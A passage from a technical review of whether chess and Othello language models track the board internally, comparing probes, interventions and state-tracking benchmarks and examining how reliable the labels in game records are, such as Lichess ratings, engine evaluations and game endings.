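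This is what one would expect of two unrelated directions, since the cosine of two random vectors in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036. The test is even weaker for models trained together with a probe, because some of those probes make almost no errors, so the direction of their gradient depends on tiny leftover inaccuracies.

The Board State Oracle, the attack based on the probe, gave similar evidence. It made the probe's reading of the board much less accurate but seldom led the model to an illegal move. It beat the Lichess model about 6% of the time and the model trained on 10 million random games 54% of the time. The random mover beat both models more often.

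When this attack succeeded, the illegal move was usually also illegal on the probe's mistaken board. If the model had chosen its move using that board, the move should have been legal on it, but only 19% of the illegal moves by the Lichess model and 14% of those by the largest random-game model were. The shares were higher for the models trained on 500,000 games, at 31% for Millionbase and 39% for random games, so a wrong board may explain more of their errors.

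All three results concern information that remains in the last layer. After that layer, the model only has to convert its activations into a score for each token, so it must already have computed which moves are plausible and no longer needs the board to do so. The last layer could therefore hold a less accurate copy of the board that does not affect the move, even if the model relied on an accurate one a few layers earlier.

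Karvonen found this pattern when editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer Lichess model. Editing layer 5 made 85.5% of the moves legal on the altered board, but editing the last layer made only 42.5% legal, barely more than the 41% with no edit. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the predictions followed the altered board. A researcher who looked only at the last layer of either model could have concluded that the board had no influence.

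Balogh and Jelasity's probes also use different labels, classifying pieces as white or black, while the earlier interventions used the player to move and the opponent. Linear probes are usually less accurate with white and black labels, yet these probes classified up to 97% of squares correctly at the last layer. The models may convert the board into a different form by that layer, or the difference may come from the notation or how the researchers trained the probes.

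Training the probe and the model together gave the result that is hardest to reconcile with the model using its internal board to predict moves. With 500,000 random games, joint training raised piece accuracy from 60% to 95%, but the legal-move rate fell slightly, from 96.3% to 96.1%. On Lichess games, piece accuracy reached 99.99%, and the legal-move rate again hardly changed. If the model predicted moves from its internal board, a much more accurate board should have led to fewer illegal moves. The middle layers may already have encoded the board well, in which case joint training only carried that information through to the end of the network. Probing the middle layers of the models trained with and without the probe could test this.

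Joint training seemed to help after random openings, although Balogh and Jelasity call its effect negligible. After 60 random plies, the random mover's success rate against the Lichess model was 50% without joint training and 34% with it. The Illegal Move Oracle's success rate was 86% without it and 80% with it. With 1,000 games per test, the random mover's 16-point difference is far too large to be sampling error, but it comes from a single pair of models and could be due to chance in their training.

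An intervention would give a more direct answer than any of these tests. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released all 48 models and 24 last-layer probes in *chess-models*. Other researchers could fit new probes to the middle layers, delete a piece from the encoded board as Karvonen did, and count the moves that fit the altered position. Doing this for the two models trained on 500,000 games would show whether the one trained on strong human play relies on its encoded board as much as the one trained on random play.

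## Models taught the board from human games, then tested on random play

Random openings made Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model less reliable. Human games may be too uniform to teach a model to follow unusual play, or they may be varied enough but next-move prediction may be too weak a training signal for the model to learn from them. The *Chess-World-Model* benchmark helps to separate these explanations because its models do not predict moves. Walker and Lyons trained these networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the full position after every move, with the true position as the target.

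This is supervised state tracking, so it shows how well a network can learn to follow the board from human games, not what it would learn about the board from predicting the next move.

The task also requires less knowledge of the rules than choosing a legal move. Each input gives a move's starting and ending squares, so the network can usually update the board by moving the piece on the first square to the second. It can do this for a bishop without having learned that bishops move diagonally. The main exceptions are castling, which also moves a rook, and en passant, which captures a pawn on a square other than the destination.

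### Three test sets and a strict measure

Each position has 75 labels. Each of the 64 squares has one, seven cover the side to move, castling rights and en passant, and the last four encode the move number and the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. Exact-state accuracy is the share of positions in which the network gets all 75 labels right. Like whole-board accuracy, it can be much lower than per-label accuracy.

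Walker and Lyons used three test sets of 10,000 games each:

- human games from Lichess, played the month after the training games
- random legal games, played to the end
- the same random games, cut to the lengths of the human ones

The study compared a transformer, which can look back at every earlier move, with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), which keep a fixed-size summary and update it after each move. The table gives exact-state accuracy for the largest version of each model, with 35 to 43 million parameters.

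| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

None of these networks trained on random games, but they get about 97% to 99% of positions exactly right in random games of human length. Human games are therefore varied enough to teach most of what a network needs to follow random play. Errors are still roughly 30 to 100 times as common as on human games, but most are small. For the transformer and SLiCE, a wrong position in the length-matched random games has little more than one wrong label on average.

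Recall of known positions does not explain the high scores on human games. About 23% of the human test positions also occur in the training games, if the counters are ignored, but accuracy on the rest is still at least 99.93%. The random games use the same 1,968 combinations of starting square, ending square and promotion as the training games, so they contain no moves that are new to the models.

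Roughly a quarter of the boards that Karvonen's probes read from the larger Lichess model may contain an error. Walker and Lyons's transformer has fewer parameters and only six layers, yet it gets almost every position from human games completely right. The errors in Karvonen's boards therefore probably come from the training objective, the notation or the probes, not from a lack of information in human games.

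### Separating unfamiliar moves from longer games

The full-length random games contain unfamiliar moves and last 328 plies on average, compared with 69 for the human games. Either difference could cause a low score on the random games.

To separate the effect of random play from that of game length, Walker and Lyons matched each human game with a random game cut to the same length. They went from the longest human game to the shortest, each time taking the shortest unused random game that was at least as long, so both sets contain 689,713 plies. The transformer's drop from 99.96% on the human games to 97.38% on the cut random games therefore can't come from longer games. Its further drop to 72.93% on full-length random games comes from the later parts of those games.

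Much of that further drop comes from errors in the counters rather than the pieces. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest full-length score, 61%, but it gets all 64 squares right in 87% of positions, second only to Mamba-3 at 92%, and both counters right in only 66%. The networks choose each part of a counter from a list of possible values, so they have little chance to learn values that rarely occur in human games. Gated DeltaNet's exact-state accuracy falls from 87% between plies 160 and 180 to 13% between plies 240 and 260. By plies 500 to 520, all four networks score zero, although each still gets at least 93% of the individual labels right.

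Whole-board accuracy therefore better measures how well the networks track the pieces in long random games. It ranges from 81% for the transformer to 92% for Mamba-3, still well below the accuracy on shorter games, so the counters do not account for the whole decline.

Matching game lengths does not control for other differences between random and human games. A random game can supply a position at ply 120 only if it did not end in checkmate or a draw before then. The later positions therefore come from a selected group of games, perhaps ones in which the kings stayed safer. Cutting games to length also removes the endings of most random games, whereas the human games run until a player wins or resigns, or both agree to a draw.

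The two kinds of game may also differ in how many pieces remain at the same ply, because people exchange pieces on purpose while a random program captures by chance. A fuller board gives a network more chances to make errors. Comparing positions with equal numbers of pieces would control for this. Walker and Lyons break down errors by type only for the full-length games, so it is unclear how many errors in the length-matched games involve the board and how many involve a counter.

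Balogh and Jelasity's limit of 150 plies for random games is less than half the average length of the full-length games here, so their models probably learned from a minority of unusually short random games.

### The gap depends on the network

Networks trained on the same human games perform very differently on random play. The transformer, with about 8 million parameters, gets 74.4% of human positions exactly right but only 39.1% of length-matched random positions, a drop of 35 percentage points. Gated DeltaNet, at about the same size, drops 11 points, from 99.1% to 88.4%.

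Doubling the transformer from 18 to 37 million parameters also helps, mostly on random games. Its score rises from 92.5% to 97.4% on length-matched random games, but only from 99.86% to 99.96% on human games. A network's score on human games can therefore be close to the maximum while its tracking of unfamiliar play is still improving.

At the largest size, SLiCE loses 3.4 percentage points between human and length-matched random games, more than the transformer's 2.6, so recurrent networks do not always have a smaller gap. Walker and Lyons report only one final training run for each network, so small differences like this could be due to chance. The larger differences at 8 million parameters show that the drop on random play is not determined by training on human games alone.

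### Next-move models on random games

A similar test for models trained only to predict moves checks whether the moves they choose are legal. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) tested Li and colleagues' Othello model, which was trained on championship games, on 1,000 random legal games. It chose a legal move 95% of the time, about as often as on championship games.

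The model's accuracy was below its average between moves 10 and 30, and after 15 random moves it chose a legal move only 88% of the time. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that it may rely on memorised patterns in the opening. They do not give its accuracy at the same points in championship games, so it is unclear how much of the dip comes from random play.

The 95% figure is also hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' test, which implied an error rate of about 14% per move when random legal moves replaced half of the model's own. Nobody appears to have explained the difference. Running both tests with the same code would show whether the model does worse when it continues from its own moves.

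In chess, Rohekar and colleagues tested a model that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained on 2.9 million human games. It made few errors after 10 to 15 random moves, but its accuracy fell steadily as the sequences grew to 40 moves. Length alone may explain some of this decline, because later positions may be harder in human games too. Comparing random and human games of the same length would address this problem.

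Rohekar and colleagues also used the last layer's attention weights to infer which earlier moves each move depended on. In both games, the models were more likely to choose a legal move when these dependencies were clearer. This correlation links errors on random play to the models' attention weights, but it doesn't show that unclear dependencies cause the errors.

A next-move model has to track the board and work out which moves are legal on it. *Chess-World-Model* tests only board tracking. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tests whether the model finds legal moves, because its transformer receives the board as input. The transformer chose a legal move in all 1,000 ordinary test positions, in 97.2% of the unfamiliar positions with extra pieces from promotion, and on 90.2% of the artificial boards crowded with knights.

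Random promotions should make extra knights and bishops more common in random games than in human ones. A model could therefore make some illegal moves in random games even if it knew where every piece stood.

Marosi and Antal tested a narrower kind of unfamiliar position by training next-move models on games without checks, then giving them pairs of boards where a check reverses which of two moves is legal. A model with 9.7 million parameters ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78%. Fully trained models did so in 93% to 97%. As in *Chess-World-Model*, the larger network did better on positions unlike those in its training games.

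### The missing test in the other direction

Walker and Lyons trained no network on random games. Their results therefore fill only half of the table needed to compare the two sources:

| Training games | Tested on human games | Tested on random games of the same lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.95% to 99.99% | 96.60% to 99.03% |
| Random | Not measured | Not measured |

The missing results are the scores of a network trained on random games, on random positions and on human games. If it also got only 97% to 99% of random positions right, the difficulty of those positions would explain the drop, rather than training on human games. Its score on human games would show whether random games also prepare a network for human play.

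Castling is one of the few chess moves that a network can't track by moving one piece to a new square. People castle in most games, but a random program probably castles much less often, because it has to clear the squares between king and rook by chance and then pick that one move. A network trained on random games might therefore see too few examples of castling to learn it.

No published study appears to have trained a chess or Othello model on human games and then tested it on random play. Balogh and Jelasity measured each model's legal-move rate on its own kind of game. They came closest to a shared test when they checked whether models could detect the end of a game, using 10,000 games that end in checkmate and 1,000 that end in stalemate. A model succeeded if it predicted the end after the final move and not before.

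The model trained on 10 million random games succeeded in 68% of these games, the Lichess model in 31% and the Stockfish model in 25%. The early endings in the Lichess games can't fully explain the gap, because all the Stockfish games end by the rules. Balogh and Jelasity do not state who or what played the test games. If people did, the result would be evidence that knowledge from random games carries over to human play, but if a random program did, the random-game model had the advantage of familiar positions.

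The models that Balogh and Jelasity released include the two needed for a proper reverse test, one trained on 500,000 random games and the other on 500,000 games from Millionbase. Measuring both models' legal-move rates on both kinds of game, at matched lengths, would give next-move prediction results for all four combinations of training and test games without any new training.

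## Which labels in a game record can be trusted

All of these experiments score models against labels from game records. The position and legal moves are exact for every source, however badly the players played. Labels for the best move, the players' strength and the end of the game are less reliable, and their reliability depends on who or what played.

### Positions

A program labels each position by replaying the moves from the start of the game. For *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons did this with python-chess, a software library that implements the rules. A blunder changes the position but doesn't make the label wrong. If a player leaves a queen where a pawn can take it, the replay puts the queen on that square.

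Errors in the record itself can do more harm. On Lichess, the server records the moves, so players can't mistype them. Lichess lists only seven games with illegal castling, none later than August 2016, in an archive of nearly 8 billion standard games. Most of the other faults it lists concern chess variants, engine evaluations or game results.

Tournament records depend more on people copying moves correctly. Replaying a game exposes a typing error that makes any move illegal, and Balogh and Jelasity use only games in which every move is legal. An error that leaves every move legal passes this filter. The replayed position is still correct for the moves the model reads, but not for the game that was played.

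The text of a game record can also be wrong when the moves are right. In *Bug/Issue*, a post on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the user nielddr reported that one copy of the Lichess archive numbered White's first move "0..." and Black's first move "1." in every game from October 2024. March 2018 seemed to have the same fault. Replaying the moves in order would still give the right positions. But Karvonen probes activations at the full stop after each move number, assuming that White is about to move. In these games Black would be about to move at that point, so the labels could be off by one ply. Karvonen's paper predates the October 2024 games.

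Some Lichess records also contain clock times, engine scores and marks such as "??" for a blunder. A model trained on these marks would learn an engine's evaluations as well as the moves. Walker and Lyons leave the clock times, scores and marks out of the input.

Duplicate games have correct labels, but they count twice in training, and a model can do well on copies in the test set by memorising them. Walker and Lyons use each game's identifier to assign it to either training or validation, and take their test games from a later month. Different players can still play identical games. Walker and Lyons also drop games shorter than ten full moves, which probably removes many of these.

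Othello records leave out passes, but a program can still recover the position because a player passes only when they have no legal move. The program has to check for this before placing each disc. If it simply alternated between Black and White, it would give the disc after a pass the wrong colour and then get later flips wrong.

Some Othello records also stop early. Yuan and Søgaard report that 99.1% of the random games run to full length, compared with 95.0% of the championship games. The shortest random game has nine moves, the fewest possible in a complete game, and ends with Black capturing every white disc. The shortest championship record has four moves, so the game can't have ended under the rules. A player may have resigned, or someone may have cut the transcript short. Either way, the recorded positions are correct, but the last one is not the end of a complete game.

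### Legal moves and best moves

In chess, the position of the pieces, the player to move, the castling rights and any possible en passant capture determine the legal moves. Replaying the game gives all of these.

The recorded move is one player's choice, not something the rules determine, and an equally strong player might have chosen another. If half of all players choose a certain move in a position, a model that always predicts it matches the record half the time. In a random game, when 30 moves are legal, no model can match the record more than once in 30 tries on average. The maximum accuracy at predicting the recorded move therefore depends on the source of the games.

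An engine can suggest a best move, but its answer depends on the search. Lichess publishes three Stockfish evaluations of one position with White to move:

| Lines reported | Search depth in plies | Positions searched | White's advantage in pawns | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 207 million | 3.11 | g2e4 |
| 2 | 34 | 93 million | 2.92 | g2e4 |
| 3 | 31 | 162 million | 1.90 | h5h6 |

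All three searches put White well ahead, but their scores differ by more than a pawn and they do not all give the same best move. Depth is only one cause. The search that reported three lines divided its computation among them, so it reached a lower depth than the two-line search despite examining more positions. The evaluations also come from different versions of Stockfish, which run in users' browsers. Lichess recommends using the deepest search when only one line is needed.

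A test that counts how often a model picks Stockfish's first choice would mark h5h6 right or wrong depending on the search. Lichess puzzles are safer because any move other than the solution must make the solver's position considerably worse, except where several moves give immediate checkmate.

Only about 6% of the games in the main Lichess archive include engine evaluations. Lichess warns that many evaluations from December 2016 and many evaluations of openings from July and August 2020 may be wrong.

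Some reported win rates also depend partly on engine evaluations. Karvonen's models can process only about 92 turns, so Karvonen stopped their games against Stockfish after 90. If Stockfish's evaluation then put one side more than a pawn ahead, Karvonen counted the game as a win for that side.

### Ratings

The Lichess archive labels its ratings "Elo", but the site uses a newer system, Glicko-2, which gives each rating a margin of uncertainty. According to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a new account starts at 1500 ± 1000, meaning there is an estimated 95% chance that the player's strength lies between 500 and 2500. The range narrows as the player completes games against established opponents and widens when the player is inactive.

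Lichess calls a rating provisional while its deviation is above 110. A 95% range extends about two deviations each way, so a rating of 1,700 with a deviation of 110 could mean a strength anywhere from about 1,480 to 1,920. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average error is

110 × √(2/π) ≈ 88 points.

A new account's recorded rating is expected to differ from the player's strength by about 400 points, so even a probe that measured strength perfectly would be expected to miss the recorded rating by that much. Karvonen's probe for exact ratings missed by 150 points on average, and some of that probably came from errors in the recorded ratings.

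These margins may be inexact. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a personal blog post on the site, argues that Lichess rates games one at a time, whereas Glicko-2 rates all the games from a set period together.

The wide gap between the two groups in Karvonen's other skill probe should keep most established players in the right group. But new accounts start at 1,500, below the weak group's limit of 1,550, so a strong player's first games fall in the weak group. The rating deviation would identify such players, but Lichess's example game header doesn't include it. The header does include the rating change after the game, which can be several hundred points for a new account, so researchers could remove games with large changes.

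A rating also applies to only one category of time control. Lichess sets the category by the estimated length of the game:

estimated seconds = starting time + 40 × seconds added per move.

A game with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move has an estimated length of 420 seconds, which makes it blitz. Games shorter than 180 seconds are bullet or ultrabullet, and games of 480 seconds or more are rapid or classical. A bullet rating of 1,700 and a classical rating of 1,700 measure a player against different groups of opponents, under very different time pressure. In a collection that mixes categories, the same rating can therefore label play of different quality.

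Lichess also warns against comparing its ratings with those of other organisations. This weakens Karvonen's suggestion that the skill vector helped little in normal games because the players in the training data were stronger than the model. The players' ratings come from Lichess, but the estimate of the model's strength comes from games against Stockfish, whose rating is on another scale.

If a player cheats by using an engine, the game record lists the engine's moves under the player's rating. When Lichess marks a player as a cheater, it checks up to 40 of that player's rated games from the previous five days and refunds points to opponents who lost rating. It refunds at most 150 points and doesn't adjust for older games. Lichess doesn't report how common cheating is, so the share of mislabelled games is unknown. Games played by declared bots are easier to remove because they have a special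 tag.

Even an accurate rating describes how a player performs over many games, and their play in a single game can be very different. In one of the example records from Lichess, White is rated 2,100 and has a roughly level position after nine moves. White then makes two moves marked as blunders, the first with 14 seconds left on the clock and the second with two, and loses on time at move 13. Karvonen's labels would put this player in the strong group.

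Average centipawn loss would describe the game itself. It is the average amount, in hundredths of a pawn, by which a player's moves worsen the position according to Stockfish. But it requires engine evaluations, which most games in the archive lack.

Ratings for Stockfish are estimates too, because its strength depends on how long it can search. The official rating of 1,320 for its lowest level assumes 120 seconds per move, far more than Karvonen could allow. Karvonen tested the effect of search time by playing this level against itself. With 0.1 seconds per move, it scored 51% against an opponent with the same time and 45% against one with 10 seconds. Search time therefore matters little at the lowest level, but Karvonen found that it matters much more at higher levels.

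### Endings

Each record in Balogh and Jelasity's collections finishes with an end token, but its meaning depends on the source. In random and Stockfish games, it means the game ended under the rules. In human games, it is partly a sign that someone is losing, because 70% of Lichess games and 94% of Millionbase games stop before the rules end them, usually just after a blunder.

Even whether a game has ended can depend on how the rules are applied. On Lichess, a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, but the game ends automatically only at the fifth. Walker and Lyons's random games stop as soon as a player could claim a draw. The same moves could therefore count as a finished game in the random data but an unfinished one in the human data.

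Balogh and Jelasity's end-of-game test avoids this problem because all its games end in checkmate or stalemate. The table gives the results for all six collections, ordered by how many of their games end by the rules. For the human collections, these numbers follow from the shares that end early.

| Collection | Games that end by the rules | Endings recognised, next-move prediction | Endings recognised, all legal moves |
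|---|---|---|---|
| Millionbase | about 28,000 | 3.9% | 0% |
| Random, 500,000 | 500,000 | 18.7% | 16.9% |
| Random, 2 million | 2 million | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Lichess | about 4.8 million | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| Stockfish | 7.9 million | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Random, 10 million | 10 million | 68.1% | 69.6% |

Early endings alone can't explain these results. No random game stops early, yet the scores for the three random collections range from 19% to 68% depending on size.

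But early endings do seem to matter for Lichess. Training on all the legal moves removes the end token wherever play could have continued, and it raises the Lichess model's score from 31% to 61%. This is about what we would expect from the random collections, given that about 4.8 million Lichess games end by the rules. The same change hardly affects the Stockfish model, whose training games have no early endings.

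The Stockfish model's low score therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is that White always played at full strength in the model's training games, so Black probably gave checkmate much less often. If Black wins many of the test games, they would contain endings that were rare in training. Scoring wins by White and wins by Black separately would test this.

### Game length and empty squares

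Differences in game length and piece count also affect probe scores, even though every position label is correct. Half of a chessboard is empty at the start, and captures empty more of it. Suppose a probe gets every empty square right and 88% of the pieces. It scores 94% with 32 pieces on the board and 97% with 16, although it is no better at identifying pieces.

This is why the square accuracy of Balogh and Jelasity's probes stays high late in the game, even though they find fewer of the pieces. Weighting occupied squares 2 to 20 times as heavily as empty ones in training improved piece accuracy only slightly.

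The published scores allow a rough estimate of how full the boards are in each collection. Piece accuracy covers squares that hold a piece or on which the probe reports one. Every error falls on such a square, so square accuracy s and piece accuracy q count the same errors. The average number of these squares is therefore about

N = 64 × (1 − s)/(1 − q).

| Collection | Average plies (standard deviation) | Estimated N | Score for always guessing "empty" |
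|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million | 97 (36) | 24 | about 62% |
| Millionbase | 75 (29) | 25 | about 61% |
| Stockfish | 81 (33) | 20 | about 68% |
| Lichess | 70 (27) | 24 | about 63% |

The estimates are approximate because N includes some empty squares that the probe gets wrong, and because the published scores are averages over positions with different numbers of pieces. They suggest that boards in random games are about as full as those in Lichess games, even though random games last 27 plies longer on average. This is probably because a random program captures less often than people do.

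Stockfish games appear to have the emptiest boards, which raises the probe's square accuracy. The Stockfish model's probe beats the probe for the model trained on 10 million random games by 0.9 percentage points on square accuracy but by only 0.5 on piece accuracy. If the estimates of N are right, emptier boards account for about four fifths of the difference in square accuracy.

Baselines from untrained networks also depend on empty squares. For the untrained chess networks, Karvonen reports F1 scores of about 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces. The baseline of about 75% of squares therefore applies to Karvonen's Lichess games and should be higher for a collection with emptier boards.

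An Othello board fills up during play, so always guessing "empty" is right for 60 of the 64 squares before the first move and for none after a full game. Game length could therefore have a large effect on this baseline. But the two Othello collections have nearly the same average length, 59.8 moves for championship games and 60.0 for random ones in Yuan and Søgaard's count. The share of empty squares therefore can't explain why probes read the board so much less accurately from the championship model.
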